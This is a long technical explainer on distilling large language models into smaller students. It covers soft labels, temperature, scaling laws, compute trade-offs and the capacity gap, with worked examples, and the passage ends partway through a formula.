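# Knowledge distillation from large to small language models: quality limits and remedies

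## How a large model teaches a small one

Knowledge distillation trains a small language model, called the student, on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. Engineers use it mostly to reduce costs. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and the more of them a model uses for each word, the more computation that word takes. A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters is far cheaper to run and may fit on a phone. If distillation goes well, the student also keeps much of the teacher's ability. How much it keeps depends on a series of choices, from which teacher to use to how the student is finally tested.

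### Tokens, probabilities and labels

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a comma. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. The Gemma 4 family of open models has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Given a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Software then uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again.

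In ordinary training, the model receives a prefix from real text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.60 gives a penalty of 0.51, and a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of 3.00. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, which is called the cross-entropy.

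In distillation, the small model's training target comes from the large model, called the teacher. A hard label is a single answer or text from the teacher, without probabilities. A soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities. Suppose the prefix is "The soup was too" and a simplified vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.70, "salty" 0.25 and "thin" 0.05. Those three probabilities are the soft label, and the hard label is "hot".

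Suppose two students both give "hot" a probability of 0.60. The first gives "salty" 0.35 and "thin" 0.05, and the second gives each 0.20. With the hard label, both have a cross-entropy loss of 0.51, because only the probability of "hot" enters the sum. With the soft label, cross-entropy adds up the penalties for all three tokens, each multiplied by the teacher's probability for that token. The first student's loss is then 0.77 and the second's is 0.84, so training favors ranking "salty" well above "thin".

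There is a tidier way to see what this loss measures. Write q(a) for the teacher's probability of token a and p(a) for the student's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the mismatch between them, and it has two directions:

Forward KL = Σ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) )

Reverse KL = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary, and both are zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Forward KL weights the mismatch by the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL by the student's, so a small student learns a different approximation of the teacher under each. For the first student above, forward KL is 0.024 and reverse KL is 0.025. For the second, they are 0.094 and 0.140.

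The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so forward KL splits into Σ q(a) log q(a) minus Σ q(a) log p(a). Rearranging gives

−Σ q(a) log p(a) = H(q) + forward KL

where the left-hand side is the soft-label cross-entropy and H(q), the entropy, measures how spread out the teacher's own probabilities are. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out the same identity. Since H(q) does not depend on the student, lowering the cross-entropy and lowering forward KL are the same job. In the soup example H(q) is 0.746, which accounts for most of both scores. A perfect copy of the teacher would still score 0.746, so a soft-label loss well above zero is no sign of failure by itself.

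### Temperature, and what the wrong answers carry

Distillation is older than today's language models. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained small neural networks to imitate ensembles, which are large groups of models whose predictions are combined. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana describe the procedure as passing unlabelled data through the ensemble, collecting its scores, and training the small network on those scores instead of the original labels. The small networks had 1000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

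Ba and Caruana then tried something similar on speech sounds. A network with a single hidden layer and about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% when they trained it on the original labels. A network of about the same size had an error rate of 21.6% when they trained it to imitate an ensemble of nine deeper networks. They concluded that the small network could represent the better solution, but training on the original labels had failed to find it. The ensemble's error rate was still much lower, at 18.5%.

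Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its present name and added a control, the temperature. This is a number T by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax:

probability of a = exp( z(a) / T ) / Σ exp( z(b) / T )

Here z(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over every token b. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Setting T = 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the soup, the square roots are 0.84, 0.50 and 0.22, which add up to 1.56. Dividing each by that total gives the last column.

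| Next token | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2.64 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| salty | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| thin | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The order is unchanged, but "hot" is now less than four times as likely as "thin", down from 14 times. Each token counts in the loss in proportion to the teacher's probability, so "thin" now has almost three times its earlier weight. From the top answer alone, a student could learn only that "hot" fits. With the softened probabilities, it can also learn that "salty" is a good alternative and that "thin" is a poorer but possible one.

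The effect is larger with a more confident teacher. *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, gives the example of an ensemble classifying a picture of a dog. The ensemble assigns a probability of 0.9 to "dog", 0.1 to "cat", one in a million to "cow" and one in a billion to "car". The last two probabilities contain useful information, that a dog resembles a cow far more than a car, but they are so close to zero that they have little effect on the loss. At a temperature of 20, each rises to more than a third of the probability of "dog".

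Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on 3s, mostly because its bias for 3, a value that affects how readily it gives that answer, was far too low. After they raised the bias, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

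Their speech experiment is closer to practical use. A model trained on the full data classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly. When a model was trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels, its accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell. A model trained on the same 3% with soft labels reached 57.0%.

The student uses the teacher's high temperature during training and a temperature of 1 afterwards. Where correct labels exist, Hinton and colleagues added a second loss on those, because a student that cannot match the teacher exactly does better to err towards the correct answer. They usually gave this loss a much lower weight. The correction that a soft label makes to each of the student's logits is ( p(a) − q(a) ) / T. Since p(a) − q(a) also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, the whole correction shrinks roughly as 1/T², and multiplying the soft-label loss by T² restores the balance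 between the two losses. At very high temperatures the procedure reduces to matching the logits directly, much as Caruana's group had done.

A higher temperature is not always better. When Hinton and colleagues cut the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. They took this as a sign that a very small student learns better by ignoring some of the teacher's least likely answers.

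### Whole sentences, and access to the teacher

A classifier gives one answer per input. A language model gives a long string of them, and an early mistake changes every prefix that follows. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, took up this problem for machine translation. Their word-level method carries the classifier recipe over directly: at each position in a human translation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for the next word. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush replaced that impossible sum with one sentence. Their recipe has three steps:

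1. Train the teacher.
2. Have it translate every source sentence in the training set, using beam search, a procedure that keeps the few best partial translations at each step.
3. Train the student on those translations with the ordinary next-word loss.

Sequence-level distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's top translation, worked even though that translation carried only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in one measurement. From English to German, an 84-million-parameter student without distillation scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when it took the likeliest word at each step. Word-level distillation raised that to 15.4 and sequence-level distillation to 18.9. The 221-million-parameter teacher scored 17.7 in the same way and 19.5 with beam search. On a graphics card, the student without beam search ran about ten times as fast as the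 teacher with it. On a smaller Thai–English dataset with beam search, however, word-level distillation scored slightly higher than sequence-level distillation, 13.6 to 13.4, and a combination of the two reached 14.2.

Kim and Rush attribute the improvement to the student no longer using its few parameters to model the teacher's whole range of possible translations. The distilled student put 16.9% of its probability on its top translation, compared with 0.9% for the undistilled one. Although the distilled student translated better, it was much worse at predicting what human translators had written. Its perplexity on the human translations, a form of cross-entropy in which lower is better, rose from 8.2 to 22.7.

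*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, lists "soft distillation" as another name for the word-level method and "hard distillation" for the sequence-level one. The two methods need different access to the teacher. Black-box distillation uses only the teacher's text, so it works with a model that someone else owns and rents out over the internet. White-box distillation uses the teacher's probabilities or internals, which normally requires having the model's files. It provides much more information per token. With Gemma 4's vocabulary, a full soft label holds 262,000 numbers, while a hard label identifies one token. But the standard soft-label loss compares the two models token by token, so it assumes that teacher and student share a vocabulary, which training on the teacher's text does not require.

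### Distillation for general ability or for one task

Kim and Rush wanted a student for one task. A developer with a similar aim, such as building a model to sort customer complaints, collects the teacher's answers to sample complaints and trains the student only on those, because the student doesn't need to resemble the teacher on other tasks.

Distillation can instead take place during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, call this distillation pretraining. At each position in the text, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token instead of the token that actually came next. Hinton's two controls matter less here. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, as Kim and Rush had when they tried 1, 1.5 and 2, probably because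 many words can follow most prefixes, so next-token probabilities are often already spread out. Busbridge and colleagues also found no clear gain from adding the true next token to the loss.

Several current families of small models come from this process. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, were trained with distillation. Google DeepMind describes the pretraining of Gemma 4 as similar but does not name distillation. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) uses distillation to add new sizes to Apertus, a fully open model family, because training every member of a family from scratch takes too much computation.

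*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes more fully how the French company Mistral AI built its small models. The company pruned a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion by removing the layers and dimensions that contributed least, then trained the pruned model to match the original's probabilities. A second round of pruning and training produced an 8-billion-parameter model, and a third produced a 3-billion-parameter one. Training with forward KL alone worked better than mixing it in any proportion with the ordinary next-token loss. The students trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3.

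On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 24-billion-parameter teacher scored 81.0 and the three students scored 79.4, 76.1 and 70.7. The students lost more on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. The teacher scored 79.3 and the students 74.9, 68.1 and 59.2, so the smallest student lost about twice as many points as it did on MMLU. After pretraining, Liu and colleagues distilled the students again, this time from a larger teacher, to turn them into assistants that follow instructions.

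### Where quality can be lost

Distillation can leave a student worse than it needed to be in five ways. First, the student may be too small for its teacher. Past some point, a stronger teacher can even produce a weaker student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Second, the teacher's answers may be wrong, in which case the student learns the errors too. Third, an ill-chosen loss can push a student with limited capacity towards the wrong compromise. Fourth, the training text may be unlike the student's own. A student trained only on prefixes from other sources must, in use, continue from its own text, including any mistakes, and on-policy training is designed to close that gap. Fifth, evaluation may fail to detect the damage. For example, BLEU alone would not have shown that the perplexity of Kim and Rush's student had nearly tripled.

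## When distillation beats ordinary training

Distillation is worth choosing only if it produces a better student than ordinary training, on real text with no teacher, would with the same compute. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple measured when this happens in pretraining. They found that distillation works better when a good teacher already exists or will have other uses, and the student's own training is fairly short. A developer who would have to train a teacher for only one student would do better to spend that compute on the student.

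### A law for the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text from the C4 dataset. Teachers and students trained on different parts of it. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1. The researchers evaluated each student by its cross-entropy loss on C4 text it had not seen.

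For ordinary training, the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens follows a known pattern:

L_O = E + ( A / N^α + B / D^β )^γ

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as the model and its training text grow. For distillation, they fitted a longer formula to 697 training runs:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [ 1 + ( L_T / (d₁ L_O) )^(1/f₁) ]^(−c₁f₁) × ( A′ / N^α′ + B′ / D^β′ )^γ′

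L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a loss of L_T, so the formula starts there. Everything after the plus sign is the cost of imperfect copying, and it has three factors:

- **L_T^(−c₀)** grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to copy.
- **The square bracket** compares the teacher with L_O, the loss this student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens.
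- **The last factor** shrinks as the student's size N and its distillation tokens D increase.

Busbridge and colleagues regard the student as the weaker learner when the ratio of L_T to L_O is below d₁, a parameter in the square bracket. The fitted value of d₁ is 1.315, but most of the bracket's change happens at lower ratios. The bracket is close to 1 for a much better teacher, about 0.11 when the two losses are equal, and close to 0 for a much worse teacher, which the student can copy almost perfectly.

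A better teacher makes fewer errors but is harder for the student to copy. Past some point, the added copying error outweighs the teacher's improvement, and the student gets worse. This is called the capacity gap.

### One student, two teachers

With the fitted values, the two formulas are:

L_O = 1.220 + ( 3355 / N^0.408 + 18186 / D^0.431 )^0.452

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−2.549) × [ 1 + ( L_T / (1.315 L_O) )^11.1 ]^(−47.0) × ( 2243 / N^0.321 + 24181 / D^0.637 )^0.764

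Take a student with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens of text and a teacher with a loss of 2.00. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Ordinary training on those tokens would give a loss of 2.37.
2. The ratio inside the square bracket is 2.00 / (1.315 × 2.37), or 0.64. Raised to the power 11.1 it is 0.007, and 1.007 to the power −47.0 is 0.72.
3. The teacher's own factor, 2.00 to the power −2.549, is 0.17.
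4. The size and token terms add up to 2.90, which to the power 0.764 is 2.26.
5. The cost of copying is 0.17 × 0.72 × 2.26, or 0.28, so the student's loss is 2.28.

The same steps for a weaker teacher and a longer training run give this table:

| Student's training tokens | Distilled, teacher's loss 2.30 | Distilled, teacher's loss 2.00 | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.36 | 2.28 | 2.37 |
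| 500 billion | 2.30 | 2.15 | 2.16 |

With 20 billion tokens, the better teacher lowers the loss by 0.10 compared with ordinary training, so the student gives the actual next token about 10% more probability on average. With 500 billion tokens, this advantage almost disappears. The weaker teacher by then produces a worse student than ordinary training does, because the student has copied it almost exactly and has nothing more to learn from it. The formula's error is about 1%, or 0.02 on these figures, so the smaller differences in the table count as ties.

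The formula does not include the teacher's size. To test whether size matters, Busbridge and colleagues distilled students of fixed size from teachers with many combinations of size and training tokens. The students' losses, plotted against the teachers' losses, fell along a single curve. According to the ordinary-training formula, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 28 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 16 billion both have a loss of 2.30, so they should produce equally good students.

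Some students had a lower loss than their teachers. This happened when the student was larger than the teacher and was trained on a limited number of distillation tokens. With more tokens, its loss rose again towards the teacher's. The formula cannot reproduce these cases because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss.

Ordinary training caught up with distillation in every case, given enough tokens or computation, but took longer for larger students. Busbridge and colleagues explain that distillation changes how a student learns but not which solutions a model of that size can represent. With unlimited text, even the best possible teacher only brings the student to the same loss as ordinary training.

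### Counting the teacher's computation

The table above treats the teacher as free. A developer may in fact have to pay to run the teacher over the student's training text, and perhaps to train the teacher as well. Let F(N) be the computation that a model with N parameters needs to process one token. Training on a token costs about three times as much, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much computation as making the prediction. The full bill is

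3 F(N_S) D_S + F(N_T) D_S + 3 F(N_T) D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the teacher's training. A common approximation is that F(N) equals 2N arithmetic operations. Busbridge and colleagues used a more exact expression, since 2N is too low for small models that read long texts, but the approximation is good enough for an example.

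Training the 1-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 160 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter teacher trained on 1 trillion tokens both have a loss of 2.00. Distilling from either would give the student a loss of 2.28. The next table shows the loss ordinary training could achieve with the same total compute.

| What the developer pays for | Operations | Tokens that would buy in ordinary training | Loss after ordinary training |
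|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.2 × 10^20 | 20 billion | 2.37 |
| Student's training, running the 3-billion teacher | 2.4 × 10^20 | 40 billion | 2.31 |
| Student's training, running the 8-billion teacher | 4.4 × 10^20 | 73 billion | 2.26 |
| Student's training, running and training the 8-billion teacher | 8.1 × 10^21 | 1.35 trillion | 2.13 |

Distillation stays slightly ahead of ordinary training when the compute for running the smaller teacher is counted. The larger teacher takes more than twice as much compute to run as the student takes to train, which eliminates the advantage. Busbridge and colleagues therefore recommend a small teacher trained on far more tokens than usual when the developer doesn't have to supply the compute to train it. If the developer does have to supply that compute but can store the teacher's predictions, a larger teacher trained on a more usual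 number of tokens is a more efficient use of compute.

When the teacher's training counts towards the compute budget, a single distilled student never beats one trained ordinarily, though the two become equal at very large compute budgets. Ordinary training directly minimises the loss on real text, which is also the measure Busbridge and colleagues use to judge the student. Distillation first trains a teacher on the same kind of text, using compute that could have gone to the student, and then loses some of what the teacher learned when transferring it.

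Distillation is easier to justify when the teacher is reused. The example student would need about 58 billion tokens, or 3.5 × 10^20 operations, to reach a loss of 2.28 by ordinary training. If a developer stored the 8-billion-parameter teacher's predictions and trained many such students on them, the compute saved would match the compute used on the teacher after a few dozen students. A company that also sells access to the teacher may already have earned back what the teacher cost.

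Soft labels also take a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, one full soft label takes 129 kilobytes, and Busbridge and colleagues estimate that storing soft labels for all of C4 would take 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11, enough to cancel the gain in the first table. Giving the true next token a 30% weight in the loss reduced this increase to 0.01 or less.

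Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a current model. Meta recorded the 256 highest logits at each position while pretraining the teacher, Muse Spark, so it did not have to run the teacher again. The student learned from these logits for the first 95% of its pretraining, then from the true next tokens for the last 5% to correct the bias from leaving out the other logits. Busbridge and colleagues had also suggested switching to ordinary training late in the run, but because it is the more efficient way to reach the lowest losses.

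### Why a distilled student learns faster

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, offer an explanation for both the early lead and its disappearance. In the earlier example, "salty" follows "The soup was too" with a probability of 0.25. In ordinary training, the correction to the student's logit for "salty" is p − 1 when the text continues with "salty" and p − 0 when it doesn't, where p is the student's probability. These corrections average p − 0.25, but each one is far from the average. With a teacher that knows the true probability, the correction is p − 0.25 every time. Both students therefore move toward the same probability, but the distilled student does so more steadily.

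Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for generalised linear models, a simple family that includes logistic regression. Their student sees only some of the teacher's inputs. Distillation and ordinary training converge on the same solution, but the distilled student's estimates vary less along the way, and the difference is larger when the correct answers are less predictable. They also trained a small version of GPT-2 on subsets of C4 sorted by how uncertain the next token was. The distilled student needed fewer steps on every subset, and the reduction was largest where the next token was hardest to predict.

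The proof assumes that the teacher has found the best possible solution for its own inputs. Real teachers have not, so a student that trains long enough on a weak teacher performs worse than one trained on the text itself.

### Perturbing the inputs

A teacher can also make predictions on inputs that are not ordinary text. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) used such inputs to improve the student without changing the loss or adding training steps. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In their most successful method, each input position holds a weighted average of the embeddings of two neighbouring tokens. "The soup was too" would become two positions, one blending "The" with "soup" and the other "was" with "too". Both models receive the same blends, and the student learns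 to match the teacher's predictions. They train on blended inputs for the first 30% of training and on normal text after that.

With a 135-million-parameter student, the method lowered the loss by 0.025 nats compared with standard distillation. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms, which all these examples use.) Standard distillation had lowered the loss by only 0.017 nats compared with ordinary training. With a 0.5-billion-parameter student, the gain was 0.020 nats, and average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 52.5% to 53.5%.

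The improvement depends on the teacher. Without one, the same blended inputs left the small student 0.03 nats worse than ordinary training. Another of Cai and colleagues' methods adds small random amounts of other tokens to each position. Perturbing only the teacher's input kept about 90% of that method's gain, while perturbing only the student's kept about a third. Making the teacher's predictions on normal text equally uncertain gained almost nothing.

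This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation works by removing noise, since random perturbation makes the teacher's targets noisier. When Cai and colleagues averaged four noisy predictions into one steadier target, the gain fell from 0.012 to 0.008 nats. They suggest that noise keeps the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions, so it learns only the patterns that persist. This explanation is tentative because repeated runs differ by similar amounts.

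The experiments were also small, at 4.2 billion and 10 billion training tokens, and a gain of 0.02 nats could disappear in a longer run. The method requires developers to run the teacher again for the perturbed stage, because they cannot reuse predictions saved from normal text as they can in standard distillation.

### Where the law stops

Song and Zheng point out that the scaling law covers pretraining on existing text, not instruction tuning, training on a teacher's written reasoning, or on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text it has just generated. The law also assumes a good supply of fresh text. When text is scarce and the student has to train on it repeatedly, distillation seems to help more. In the runs by Cai and colleagues, standard distillation beat ordinary training by 0.017 nats on fresh text and by about 0.06 nats when the students trained on the same 262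 million tokens 16 times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, with limited data, distillation from a model of the student's own size can beat well-tuned ordinary training.

Loss on familiar text is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Busbridge and colleagues found that it tracked results on several simple English tasks, but most of their models did little better than guessing on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested this directly by training 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and distilling each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using a loss that combined the teacher's probabilities with the true next token.

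On new text from the same source as the training data, their results support the law. When the teacher's probabilities had a high weight in the loss, the teacher's loss was enough to predict the student's improvement. On 11 other collections of text, the teacher's loss was not enough, and some smaller teachers improved the student more than larger ones with a lower loss. Across 15 benchmarks, a teacher of the student's size trained on 300 billion tokens raised accuracy by 4.3% relative to ordinary training. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same number of tokens raised it by 2.8%. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on only 30 billion tokens raised it by 1.3%, although it made the student worse at predicting text like its training data. These figures exclude the compute used for the teacher.

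Lu and Liu found that learning from the teacher alone was generally worse than mixing in the true next token, while Busbridge and colleagues saw little difference. They disagree mostly about weak teachers, but both found that the weaker the teacher, the more weight the true next token should have.

When a student is trained for one task, different measures of its quality may follow different curves. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes students half the size of their teacher that learned to classify text from the teacher's written reasoning. As the training set grew, the students chose the right class more reliably, but the probabilities they attached to their choices improved at first and then got worse.

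On-policy distillation appears to follow a different law. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, paired teachers and students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted a formula to the share of problems that each student still got wrong at its best:

student's error ∝ N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

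Here N_T counts only up to the size of the student. Doubling the student's size cuts its errors by about 19%. If two teachers are equally accurate, the student of the one with twice the parameters makes about 21% more errors, so the teacher's size matters as well as its accuracy. The 21% estimate is shaky because teachers' accuracy almost always rose in exact proportion to their size in the main experiment, and Bao and colleagues could separate the two effects only by adding five runs with less accurate teachers.

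The formula also doesn't account for the drop in the smallest students' performance when the teacher was much larger than they were. The 0.5-billion-parameter student did best with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, solving 40.8% of the problems, but solved only 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

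## Choosing a teacher the student can learn from

For most students, the capacity gap that Bao and colleagues saw in their smallest student is a poor reason to avoid the strongest teacher. Whether the task suits distillation and how many correct answers the teacher can supply matter more. The gap is clearest in students of about half a billion parameters, and even there it varies greatly from task to task.

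### A rule for the teacher's size

Researchers first found the capacity gap in image classifiers, where Cho and Hariharan reported it in 2019. A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a remedy called the teacher assistant, a model of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. *Beyond One-Step Distillation* (Yim, Ko and Bharadawaj, 2026) recounts that chains that shrank one step at a time produced the best students, followed by chains that skipped steps, and then direct distillation. For language models, *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) gave a theoretical reason to expect a best teacher size. That reason involves the same trade-off between the teacher's quality and the student's copying error as the scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues.

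Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, looked for the best size directly. They took models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, pruned each one to several smaller sizes, and distilled the full model into its pruned versions. For a student of a given size, the best teacher was about 2.5 times as large, and the results fell almost exactly on a straight line. The rule also held in a larger test. A 3-billion-parameter student of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 28.5 on MMLU and 22.5 on DROP, a reading test. A student of the same size from the 13-billion-parameter version scored 26.8 and 18.9. (Guessing scores about 25 on MMLU.)

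In this design, however, the student is made by pruning its own teacher. A 3-billion-parameter student keeps about 40% of a 7-billion-parameter model but less than a quarter of a 13-billion-parameter one, so the heavier pruning could explain the weaker result with the larger teacher. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, object that in practice teacher and student are usually trained separately. The factor of 2.5 doesn't carry over reliably to such pairs. Bao and colleagues' smallest student did best with a teacher six times its size.

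### Small students and long reasoning

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared two pairs of teachers for reasoning tasks. The students trained on rationales, the written working that a teacher gives along with its answer. One pair was Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The other was two 32-billion-parameter models, one of which, QwQ-32B-Preview, writes much longer rationales. Each teacher attempted training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers in a pair had solved. They then trained students on one teacher's rationales or the other's and compared the students' scores on five mathematics tests.

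Students of up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long rationales or from the larger teacher, and often did better with shorter or simpler rationales. The disadvantage of a larger teacher shrank quickly as student size increased. At 3 billion parameters, a Qwen student already scored 0.3 points higher with the larger teacher, and a Llama student scored 1.6 points higher. To address this, Li and colleagues proposed mix distillation, which takes one in five rationales from a large or long-reasoning teacher and the rest from a smaller or short-reasoning teacher.

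Kajitsuka and colleagues reran this experiment with the original code and data, but also measured the students' performance before distillation. Most of the students had become worse. The original comparison had therefore mostly ranked teachers by how much damage they did, which is little help in choosing a teacher that will improve a student.

They found two more faults in the protocol. First, it kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's main advantages of solving more problems and harder ones. This is a sensible control for an experiment on the quality of rationales, but a developer would use every correct answer available. Second, some students were larger than their teachers. Such pairs can show that a mismatch exists, but distilling to save on running costs requires a student smaller than its teacher.

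It is still unclear why good solutions should make a student worse. The students were instruction-tuned models that already did well at mathematics. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that training on the solutions made them forget some of what they knew, pulled them towards an unfamiliar style, or replaced good habits because the new rationales were of lower quality than the ones their developers had used.

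Mix distillation appeared to work because of an incidental difference in training settings. Li and colleagues used 20 examples for each update of the student's parameters in the mixed runs and only 2 in the ordinary runs. Both kinds of run went through the data twice, so with 4,500 examples the mixed runs made about 450 updates and the ordinary ones 4,500. If training harms the student, fewer updates do less harm, which can make mixing look helpful. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used 20 examples per update in the ordinary runs too, the large teacher's rationales alone did as well as the mixture or better. They tested only a 7-billion-parameter student, however, and Li and colleagues had found the problem in students of 3 billion parameters or fewer, so mixing might still help those.

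### Tasks on which distillation helps

Kajitsuka and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, to compare teachers where the choice of teacher matters in practice. They gave every model the same prompt with a few worked examples and picked the 15 tasks on which the teachers' average score beat the students' by more than 30 percentage points. Each task had about 150 training examples and 100 test examples. This time each teacher contributed all its correct answers, and every student was smaller than its teacher.

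These are their average accuracies over the 15 tasks, in percent. The scores before distillation come from all the examples, including those later used for training.

| Student's parameters | Before distillation | 14-billion teacher | 72-billion teacher | Short-reasoning teacher | Long-reasoning teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
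| 3 billion | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Distillation raised the averages by 12 to 35 points, while choosing one teacher over the other in a pair changed them by less than 5. Only the smallest student did better with the smaller teacher. No student did better on average with short reasoning, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found in mathematics.

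Kajitsuka and colleagues also counted the tasks on which the weaker teacher produces the better student at the smallest sizes and its advantage shrinks or reverses as students grow. They left out tasks on which some students had not improved. The pattern appeared in 8 of the remaining 11 tasks for small versus large teachers, 2 of 10 for short versus long reasoning, and 1 of 5 with teachers from Google's Gemma 2 family.

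These counts are uncertain because most rest on a single training run and about 100 test questions. In one task, the model has to follow objects as people swap them. With three objects, the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 95% after learning from the smaller teacher and 69% after learning from the larger one. With seven objects, it scored 39% with the smaller teacher and 56% with the larger. There is no obvious reason for a capacity gap to reverse on a longer version of the same puzzle.

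Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that noise is more likely to hide a capacity gap than to create one, since the weaker teacher has to beat the stronger one. But if both taught equally well, the weaker teacher would still win at the smallest student size about half the time, and a lead due to chance tends to shrink at the next size. They also repeated four tasks with three random seeds each and found no capacity gap that stood out from the variation between runs. However, they chose those four because distillation had failed on them or no gap had appeared, so none of the eight tasks with the pattern was repeated. The figure of 8 in 11 could therefore be too high or about right.

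The benefit of a much stronger teacher is better established. In a task that involves completing a sequence of brackets, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 of the training examples and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. The 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 49.7% over three runs with the stronger teacher and 13.0% with the weaker one.

Most of this advantage came from the number of examples, as the stronger teacher provided nearly twice as many. When Kajitsuka and colleagues restricted both teachers to the 44 examples both had solved, the average difference between their students fell from 18.5 points to 3.25, so the stronger teacher's rationales were apparently not much better to learn from.

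### Two explanations

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a narrow student has no room for everything the teacher represents. Inside a language model, each layer passes on a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The model represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of those numbers. Only a few features are active at a time, so a model can store many more features than it has numbers, with some overlap between them. If each feature is active with probability p, the number of features that fit is roughly

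features = width × 1 / ( p ln(1/p) )

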